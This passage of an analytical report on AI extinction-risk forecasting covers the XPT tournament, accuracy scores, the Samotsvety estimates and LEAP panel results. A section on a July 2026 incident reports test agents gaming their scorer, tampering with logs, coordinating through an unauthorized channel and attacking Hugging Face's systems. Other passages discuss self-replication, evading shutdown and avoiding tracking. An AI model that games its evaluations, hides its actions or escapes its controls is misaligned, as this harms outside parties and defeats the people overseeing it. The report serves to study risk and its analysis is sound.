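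That is encouraging for the method, but FRI compared the questions with popular ones, not with the best cruxes from the 2023 study. FRI had already considered ideas from the interviews when it chose those cruxes. Only superforecasters supplied the forecasts, so the result doesn't show which questions would be most informative to people with high estimates of AI risk.

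## Have any of those events happened?

The closest match so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in probably doesn't satisfy the METR question, which is the most likely to bring the two groups closer. But it may partly satisfy the question about developers trying to disable an AI that has sought power. Several of the other questions can't be settled before 2030.

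The verdicts below are this report's interpretations of the criteria that Rosenberg and colleagues published, not rulings by the panels that would decide unclear cases.

### What can be settled early

Most of the cruxes ask whether something will happen by 2030, so any that have resolved by 2026 must have resolved "yes." The gap should narrow mainly if the METR question resolves "no," which can't happen before the deadline.

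Yael, the concerned participant in the earlier example, gave the METR finding a 31.5% chance and put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%. Suppose the finding was equally likely to arrive in any given month, and nobody has made it by the halfway point in early 2027. The chance that it still arrives by the deadline is then about 17%, and Yael's estimate of the risk of catastrophe should have fallen to 21.3%. In practice, her estimate should probably fall by less, because AI keeps improving and so the finding was always more likely to come in 2029 than in 2023.

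Seven of the 36 questions that resolve by 2030 depend on measurements that nobody can make until that year. For one of them, the skeptics' most informative question, FRI would have to survey the XPT superforecasters again in 2030. The others concern AI's forecasting skill, average US economic growth, technology's share of the S&P 500, two opinion polls and a survey of scientists.

The war question has an earlier cutoff because it requires two of the four powers to have been officially at war for at least a year by January 1, 2030. The war would therefore have to begin by the start of 2029. No such war has begun. Russia's invasion of Ukraine doesn't count, because Ukraine isn't one of the four.

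### Tests of self-replication

The METR question requires AI to be able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in real or near-real conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in late 2025 that models' success rate on some self-replication tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60%, but that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

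These two statements are compatible because an AI has to complete every step to spread. If there were five necessary steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each one, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time.

Zoe and Stella, both from the concerned group, expected evading shutdown to be the hardest of the three abilities. Zoe pointed out that copies running on rented cloud computers leave logs, which people could use to track down the copies. To avoid this, an AI would need to run on other hardware, perhaps by hacking into it, which Zoe thought would be quite hard by 2030.

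The institute's evidence suggests that the criteria were not met in late 2025. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used newer models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents worked in separate environments that were supposed to be isolated. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research employee who helped investigate the incident, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorized. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

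OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. The agents communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, and reached the internet and other organizations' systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model it had not released.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but METR later concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, the agents were trying to get a better score. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

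Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company worked out only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the security news site CyberScoop reports that the behavior first emerged in May.

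Outside investigators have checked only part of this story. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine July 7 to 13. Three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. METR states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The findings are therefore good evidence about the week of the attack, but the account of the preceding two months comes mostly from OpenAI.

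### Is this what the skeptics asked for?

Those events have partly happened. Many skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behavior in the real world. Kim's reaction to the METR finding would have depended on whether the danger was real or a model had merely passed "a toy model threshold of some researchers". The July attack was real and hit a company uninvolved in the test.

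James had listed reasons why a METR finding might not mean disaster:

- The abilities might be very weak.
- The AI might have them without ever using them in the real world.
- It might do no harm.
- It might be unable to improve itself.
- The finding would probably make people work harder on alignment and safeguards.

The break-in answers James's points about real-world use and harm, at least for hacking, but it doesn't show that an AI can improve itself. James was also right to expect a response, since OpenAI has published plans to secure its research systems, monitor its models more closely and improve their alignment.

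However, none of the actions in OpenAI's summary amounts to an AI copying itself or resisting shutdown, which were central to the skeptics' fears about the METR finding. The hundreds of agents that coordinated without permission look a little like the hard-to-control agents that worried Gus, but these agents were trying to do well on a test.

The incident also fits the skeptics' arguments, because hacking a company to improve a test score is the kind of ordinary misbehavior that Eve did not think could end the world. A concerned participant could reply that it is also a small example of instrumental convergence, because the agents gained access and shared information while pursuing a goal unrelated to power. The two sides can agree about what happened in July and still disagree about whether a more capable AI would go much further.

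The skeptics and the concerned group could also disagree about the safeguards. OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe, which supports the skeptics' view that people can control AI with sensible precautions. But OpenAI chose to run the models with reduced safeguards and then missed the warnings, and the concerned group expects that sort of carelessness from AI companies.

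The incident weakens two of the concerned group's more hopeful arguments. One is Ume's view that an AI that openly showed such abilities would probably be safe. Ume also allowed that a misaligned AI might be skilled enough to be dangerous but foolish enough to reveal itself. The July agents seem closer to that case, since OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

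The other is Zoe's view that a METR finding would show testers were doing their job well. In July, the discovery came after the agents had attacked another company, which is much less reassuring than finding the same abilities in a controlled test.

Even a clear METR finding might not raise the skeptics' estimates much. The main results put the median skeptic's estimate after such a finding at 1%, but an appendix describes the median change as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. An incident that meets only some of the criteria would presumably have a smaller effect.

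Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that people's answers to these questions depended on what they imagined. Someone who already feared AI might picture it resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture something that only technically counted. Asking the original 22 participants about the July incident would avoid this problem, because they would all be considering the same event.

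### Other questions the break-in bears on

| Question | What the break-in contributes | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | Hacking and access to outside systems | Replication, evading shutdown, and an evaluator's finding that AI has all three | Not met by this incident |
| Developers try to disable their own AI, which cost at least $10 million, after it seeks power | Hacking, and getting around OpenAI's controls | Clear evidence that OpenAI tried to disable the AI system itself | Partly met |
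| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | Days of attempts to fool a test's scorer | Sustained deception of people | Unclear |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | A real attack on a company | Harm on anything like that scale | Not met by this incident |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group confirm an in-principle solution to alignment | OpenAI's admission that alignment failed | A solution, and the experts' agreement | Not met by this incident |

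The question about disabling an AI comes closest to a yes. The agents engaged in hacking and got around their developer's attempts to restrict them, either of which would count as seeking power. The main model involved almost certainly cost more than $10 million, since OpenAI compares it to GPT-5.6 Sol in scale. The remaining doubt is whether containing the agents counts as trying to "disable or destroy" the AI system, since a company can stop the agents and keep the model.

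If this did count, the two groups' estimates would probably be further apart. Based on their median answers, the gap would grow from 19.9 percentage points to 29.8.

One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. FRI used the same term for the far larger disasters in its questions. For its longer question about two escalating disasters, FRI explained that AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without the technology, but that a terrorist who used AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon could count. The Hugging Face attack could therefore be a serious warning about AI without resolving any of the questions about mass harm.

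### What happened to the expected regulation?

When Participant 8 became less worried in 2023, they thought it "somewhat likely" that at least the European Union and the United States would adopt regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk. Participant 2, whose estimate fell the most, thought coordination and a slowdown in research had become more likely.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. American policy has been less consistent. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California passed a law requiring safety disclosures from large AI developers.

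Participant 8's prediction was therefore at least partly right about adoption. It is much harder to establish whether these laws meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction. Participant 2 had hoped for more than disclosure, and neither voluntary commitments nor a law in one state amounts to international coordination.

These measures don't settle FRI's own regulation questions either. The longer question concerns federal policy, so executive orders can count as evidence but California's law can't. If the answer is unclear, a panel of forecasters will decide, with each side recommending half of its members. The question about an international pause requires an enforced agreement, so a company stopping its own research would not count.

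All the concerned participants said they would be less worried if the United States implemented at least four of Muehlhauser's ideas. But they often expected particular policies to change their estimates only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this seems inconsistent with the large reductions a few of them made during the study. That makes it hard to infer from the 2023 answers how these people would react to the policies that followed. Anyone who became less worried because they expected strong regulation should become more worried again if it doesn't arrive.

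The most worried skeptic had expected regulation to hold back open-source AI. That reason for worrying less also looks weak now, because companies have continued to release powerful models for anyone to download, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025.

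## Which group forecast AI progress better, and does that show whose extinction estimate to trust?

The AI experts forecast AI progress better. In 2022 they gave an average probability of 24.6% to four results that AI systems went on to achieve by mid-2025, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. But across all the subjects FRI could score, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who forecast well gave similar estimates of long-run risk to those who forecast badly. So far, the scores are weak evidence about whose extinction estimate to trust.

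### How FRI scored the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its first accuracy scores for the XPT in September 2025. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by then. (The XPT had 59 questions, so the 172 presumably counts each date in a question separately.) The 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

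FRI reports accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary among forecasters. The questions used different units, including dollars per kilogram of hydrogen, percentages on a test, and the probability of an event, so averaging the raw errors would be meaningless. Standardizing solves this by comparing each person's accuracy with other people's. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median did better than about 84% of forecasters.

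A standardized score is therefore relative. If everyone badly underestimates AI, the people who underestimate it slightly less will score well.

### The AI forecasts

Three of the four AI results were scores on benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare models. MATH consists of problems from high school mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group gave in 2022 to results that AI has long since passed:

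| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts gave the higher probability every time, but their probabilities were also too low. If four events each have about a 25% chance, one should happen on average, but all four did.

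Counted as a single event, these four results favor the experts' view of AI progress by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios in the last column would raise that to about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results are independent, and they are far from it. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have given higher probabilities to all four, so the superforecasters' lower probabilities may all reflect the same mistake.

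An earlier experiment had a similar outcome. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, collected benchmark forecasts from AI experts and superforecasters between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both groups underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the true results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The XPT's superforecasters also underestimated spending on computing power. By 2023, companies had already exceeded their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024.

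### Why the experts didn't win overall

The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Experts answering questions in their own fields scored nearly the same as superforecasters.

Climate technology was one subject on which the experts did worse. Both groups expected more progress than there was, and the experts expected the most:

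| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tons a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

These errors suggest that the experts may have done better on AI for another reason: specialists may tend to expect their technology to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so. The climate forecasts came from different specialists, so they don't show that the AI experts have this tendency, but they do show that expecting fast progress doesn't reliably produce accurate forecasts. The superforecasters overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 32, so they don't always assume that little will change.

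Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute had also collected. Those members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, or at about the third percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue.

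Those methods did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Always predicting no change works very well on such questions, but it would have done terribly for the MATH benchmark, and it could never predict an unprecedented disaster.

Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, though the evidence is weak. They were not more accurate than extending the trend. The improvement from taking medians is some reason to prefer a group's median extinction estimate to any one member's, but it doesn't help in choosing between two groups' medians.

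### Accuracy and estimates of risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on the distant future deserved more trust. It divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

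A real connection could exist without showing up in these data. Among all 169 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be significant by the usual test (a perfect correlation is 1). Among the 30 or so AI experts alone, it must exceed about 0.36.

Luck makes a connection harder to detect. Over 38 questions, a good forecaster can be unlucky and a bad one lucky, and questions that nearly everyone gets right do little to tell the two apart. The effect on the correlation is roughly:

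observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and estimated risk would appear as 0.15, about the smallest correlation detectable in a sample of 169 people. FRI's result therefore makes a strong correlation unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one, positive or negative.

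The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Someone deciding whom to trust about AI might care more about accuracy on the AI questions alone, where the group with the higher estimates of risk did better. But there are only a handful of those questions, and they mostly measure the same thing.

In 2022, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were also the least worried about AI extinction, which seemed to favor lower estimates. If the same people also tend to predict events well, the most accurate forecasters in the 2025 scores should have been less worried than the others, but they were not.

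This doesn't refute the earlier argument, because a chain of two modest correlations is very weak. If skill at predicting forecasts correlated at 0.3 with both low estimates of risk and accuracy about events, the correlation between accuracy and low estimates might be only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The XPT was too small to distinguish that from zero.

The 2022 finding may also have a simpler explanation. People often assume that others think as they do. A superforecaster who makes this mistake but holds a typical superforecaster's view will predict other superforecasters' answers well, while someone who makes it and puts the risk at 20% will predict them badly. People with low estimates would then tend to score well even if nobody had any special insight into AI.

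### Do the misses on AI discredit the low estimates?

Many of the low extinction forecasts rested partly on the belief that dangerous AI was a long way off, but the people who held that belief had underestimated how fast AI would improve over just three years. This weakens one of the reasons for their low forecasts, and they should probably expect dangerous AI to arrive sooner than they did in 2022.

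In FRI's survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. When FRI asked both groups to assume that it would, the superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was only 1%, against the AI experts' 6%. Being wrong about the pace of AI could therefore explain part of the gap between the groups, but not the sixfold difference that remained under the same assumption about AGI.

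The rest of the disagreement is about what a very capable AI would do and whether people could control it. A model's score on school mathematics problems is weak evidence about either. The skeptics in the 2023 study expected very powerful AI by 2100 but still gave tiny estimates of the risk.

The superforecasters' misses may reflect a more general problem. If they didn't understand language models well enough to forecast a test score, their views on how such systems would behave may be no better informed, including their 1% estimate of extinction risk if AGI arrives. That suspicion is reasonable, although the 2023 skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their estimates. A similar doubt applies to the experts, who also underestimated AI progress. If AI generally progresses faster than forecasters expect, both groups may need to raise their risk estimates, and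 the gap between them might not shrink.

Using the AI results to weight the two groups' extinction estimates assumes that whichever group is right about benchmarks is also right about extinction, but FRI found no general connection between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Someone who trusted the groups equally in 2022 might have averaged the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% to get 1.7%. If the assumption held, AI results favoring the experts by 3 to 1 would raise the weighted average to 2.3%, and results favoring them by 65 to 1 would raise it to almost 3%.

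### Does the superforecasters' record support them?

In the XPT, the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall, and they were less accurate on AI progress. Ordinary people had sometimes matched or beaten experts in earlier tournaments, but that record would be a strong argument for the superforecasters' extinction estimate only if the same skill applied to AI extinction.

The superforecasters' earlier record came mainly from short-range geopolitical questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that uses AI to make forecasts, notes that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others. It adds that experts are often poor forecasters in their own fields, so doubts about the superforecasters do not automatically favor the experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* accepts that tracking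 people's records can greatly improve short-range forecasts but says that extending this to long-range questions is an open problem.

Even a perfect record on ordinary questions would not show that someone can tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% risk. If one forecaster gave each of a long series of unrelated disasters a 3% chance and another gave each 0.38%, every disaster that failed to happen would be evidence for the lower forecast by a factor of 99.62 ÷ 97, or about 1.027. It would take about 112 non-events in a row to favor the lower forecast by 20 to 1, and a single disaster would cancel out nearly 80 of them. No forecaster has a record like that on risks comparable to human extinction.

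Karger has not treated either group's estimate as the truth. In the 2024 podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, released a year before FRI published the accuracy scores, he suggested that the superforecasters might not know enough about the topic, or that the experts might be biased toward overestimating the risks. He also said that the two groups "might both be wrong", and that all the estimates could be too high or too low, because researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

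Karger still thinks the numbers are useful as a starting point. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and anyone who disagrees with the forecasts can say by how much and why. He wants something similar for existential risk, where people in policy debates often assume that a danger is large enough to matter without saying how large. Forecasts can serve this purpose even if they are wrong, as long as nobody mistakes them for measurements.

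In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), Scott Alexander wrote that he had lowered his own estimate after seeing the superforecasters' low ones in the XPT, but was "not going to keep updating on every new study". He was right not to lower it again in response to the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Its skeptics came from the XPT, and FRI had picked them for their low estimates, so he would have been counting much of the same evidence twice.

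This reasoning doesn't apply to the 2025 scores, which compare forecasts with events instead of reporting the same people's opinions again. Anyone who lowered their extinction estimate in 2023 because they trusted superforecasters' accuracy has some reason to raise it partway back.

Alexander also wondered whether superforecasters are unusually divided on AI. He knew at least ten who were very concerned about it, though that might be cherry-picking, since someone who knows enough superforecasters may be able to find ten who believe almost anything. If their opinions do fall into two clusters, he asked whether taking the median still works. He half-jokingly suggested checking whether religious superforecasters believe in Judgment Day. If they do, that would be another future event that sharply divides superforecasters, and perhaps another subject on which their skill doesn't help.

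In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, one of the 2023 skeptics objected to the idea that the group saw no risk. The commenter wrote that the skeptics broadly agreed that AI risk was serious and neglected, and that even a 0.1% to 1% chance was frighteningly high. Trusting the superforecasters would therefore not mean ignoring the problem.

### The forecasters who said 25%

Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong track records, gave a far higher estimate in September 2022, at almost the same time as the XPT. It put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25% (Samotsvety, 2022). The eleven contributors' estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%, so even the lowest matched the XPT experts' median for extinction.

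The two figures measure different things. A takeover that left most people alive would count for Samotsvety but not for the XPT. Samotsvety's question was also conditional on no other catastrophe happening before someone built AI that could plan and act strategically at an advanced level. Both differences raise Samotsvety's number.

The group also combined its forecasts differently, dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If the remaining forecasts were 10% and 50%, for example, the odds would be 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%.

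A second Samotsvety question allows a closer comparison, because it defined AGI in nearly the same words as FRI's survey after the XPT. Assuming AGI by 2070, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, with a range from 4% to 98%. The XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 under the same assumption. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, and Samotsvety's question had no deadline for it, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole 38-fold gap. The groups also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, with Samotsvety giving a 32% chance within 20 years and the XPT superforecasters giving 13% by 2070.

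Samotsvety has a good short-range record, having finished at the 98th percentile in a forecasting contest that Alexander ran. The combined forecast from Metaculus did slightly better, at the 99.5th percentile, and Metaculus had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1.9%. Forecasters can evidently do well in such contests while holding very different views of AI risk.

Eli Lifland, who co-founded the group and published its forecasts, ranked them above a superforecaster aggregate but admitted that he was biased. He had some good reasons. Most members had at least skimmed Joe Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI and had discussed it section by section over several weeks. About five had some expertise in AI, and a few were superforecasters.

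But Samotsvety had recruited some of its members through social connections, which gave it more people from effective altruism, a movement that has devoted much of its attention to AI risk. Lifland tried to correct for this by separately calculating the estimate of the five forecasters who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining. They put the chance of a takeover at 14%, a little over half the full group's estimate. That suggests the members' backgrounds influenced the result, though this was a group of only five, and they had since discussed AI with the other members, so their estimate was not very independent. The XPT's estimate came from 88 superforecasters, and the tournament offered cash prizes.

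### What 2030 will add

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* notes that FRI promised to award prizes after that date for accuracy on these questions, so participants had a direct reason to answer them carefully. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

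The table shows how much that question and the two on AI risk could change the balance between the groups. Each factor is the ratio of the probabilities that the groups gave to the outcome:

| By 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters | A yes favors the experts by | A no favors the superforecasters by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 9% | 1% | 9 | 1.09 |
| AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 1.003 |
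| AI extinction | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 1.0002 |

Reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe would barely support the superforecasters over the experts, because the experts also thought a catastrophe by then was very unlikely. The Bostrom question could strongly support the experts, but its answer depends on one philosopher's judgment of what counts as AGI.

Some of the other questions are about AI's effects on the economy, and FRI will compare those forecasts with American spending on computer research and development, the share of adults in the labor force in rich countries, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. Another question, from *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, is how much developers will have spent on computing power for the largest AI experiment. The economic questions are closer than benchmark scores to what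 the groups disagreed about in 2022, when the experts expected AI to have much larger consequences than the superforecasters did, but they don't test whether an AI would turn against people.

The 2030 questions will also show whether the participants who forecast well over three years still do so over eight. On some of these questions it will be hard to tell which group was more accurate, since both expected about two international public health emergencies that would each kill at least 10,000 people. FRI plans to check again whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views on existential risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a faster approach, with frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and separate track records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

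## What have expert panels since 2025 said about AI catastrophe?

In May and June 2026, the median expert on FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. The median superforecaster on the panel put it at 2.4%. When the experts assumed that AI would progress rapidly before 2030, their median rose to 10%. Compared with the experts, the superforecasters gave a lower probability to AI killing a tenth of humanity but a higher probability to much smaller AI disasters.

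### The panel

FRI started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to continue it until 2028. In each round, which FRI calls a wave, panelists answer new questions and explain their reasoning in writing. Many of the outcomes will become known within a few years, so FRI can track whose forecasts prove accurate. When it introduced the panel in November 2025, there were 339 experts:

| Field | Experts | Background |
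|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 119 | Staff of organizations such as RAND, Brookings, Epoch AI and AI Now |
| Computer science | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economics | 68 | 54 are professors |

The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers FRI weights to represent the US population. Not everyone answers every wave. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered in August and September 2025.

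Experts from different fields, including economists and people who build AI, gave similar forecasts. FRI compared the fields in pairs on the questions about AI progress in the first three waves and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts still disagreed a great deal, so a LEAP median is the middle of a wide range of opinion rather than a consensus. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

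The 2025 waves covered subjects other than catastrophe. The first was about AI progress in general, the second science and medicine, and the third the adoption of AI and its effects on society. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes the fourth wave, which was about AI research, technology companies and the building of data centers. When a reader asked about risk in November 2025, an FRI researcher replied that FRI usually studied risks in separate projects, with specialists in the particular danger, but would include some risk questions in later waves. FRI asked about security and geopolitics, the economy, robotics and AI timelines before asking about AI catastrophe in the ninth wave.

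### Slow and rapid progress

Several of FRI's questions depend on how advanced AI will be by the end of 2030, so FRI wrote slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. It writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself.

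In Wave 1, each panelist predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. On average, the experts predicted 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Panelists were predicting other people's judgments, as with reciprocal scoring in the XPT. A vote lets FRI score forecasts about something as loosely defined as the state of AI.

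FRI first reported the 23% as the experts' probability of rapid progress. Readers on an online forum pointed out that it was a predicted share of votes, and FRI corrected its report that month. One reader compared the figure to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

The answer is a poor guide to probability, because panelists with different expectations can give the same one. For example, one panelist might be sure that the panel will be divided in 2030, with 23% choosing the rapid scenario. Another might think there is a 23% chance that rapid progress will be so obvious that everyone chooses it, and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 23% chance.

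Multiplying the LEAP experts' risk estimate for the rapid scenario by 23% therefore doesn't give their overall risk estimate. In Wave 9, FRI avoided this problem by also asking for the risk without specifying a scenario.

### What changed between summer 2025 and spring 2026

Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, repeated a question from Wave 1 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

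Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average expected level among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, because the superforecasters raised their forecasts more than the experts did. In the XPT and the 2023 study, nearly all the narrowing had come from the more worried group. Dropout might explain the narrowing in the XPT but not this change, since FRI compared the same people's answers.

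The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The probability that experts gave to the most extreme outcomes, Level 9 or above, rose only slightly, from 32% in Wave 1 to 35% in Wave 8.

The scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so none of this is a change in estimated risk. A technology that cured every disease could rank as high as one that killed a tenth of humanity. About 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

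In Wave 8, the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. FRI asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, which it defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it by 2047 and the median expert by 2050.

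The superforecasters also expected faster progress in the short run than the experts did. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

Both groups' forecasts may still have been too low. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that any AI could complete with that reliability took people about an hour and a half. The superforecasters expected this to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the experts expected 3.4. Within three weeks, on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase that both groups had forecast for the rest of the year.

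### The forecasts of catastrophe

Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and used the XPT's definition of an AI catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians for the slow and rapid scenarios. The medians without a scenario come from a Bloomberg article of September 2026, which a Greek news site summarized in insider.gr's *Bloomberg*:

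| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no scenario | Experts, rapid progress | Superforecasters, no scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |

The figures that don't assume a scenario are second-hand, but the experts' figures among them are consistent with FRI's own. For every date, they fall between FRI's medians for the slow and rapid scenarios.

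When no scenario is specified, the experts' median is three times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about twice theirs for 2100. The superforecasters' estimates are close to the experts' estimates for a scenario with slow AI progress. This is probably because the superforecasters think AI of a given ability is less dangerous, not because they expect slower progress, since in Wave 8 they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

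Assuming rapid progress roughly doubled both groups' estimates, according to insider.gr. That would put the superforecasters near 5% by 2100, still about half the experts' 10%. This also suggests that the groups don't disagree mainly about the pace of AI. If they did, assuming the same pace should have brought their estimates closer together.

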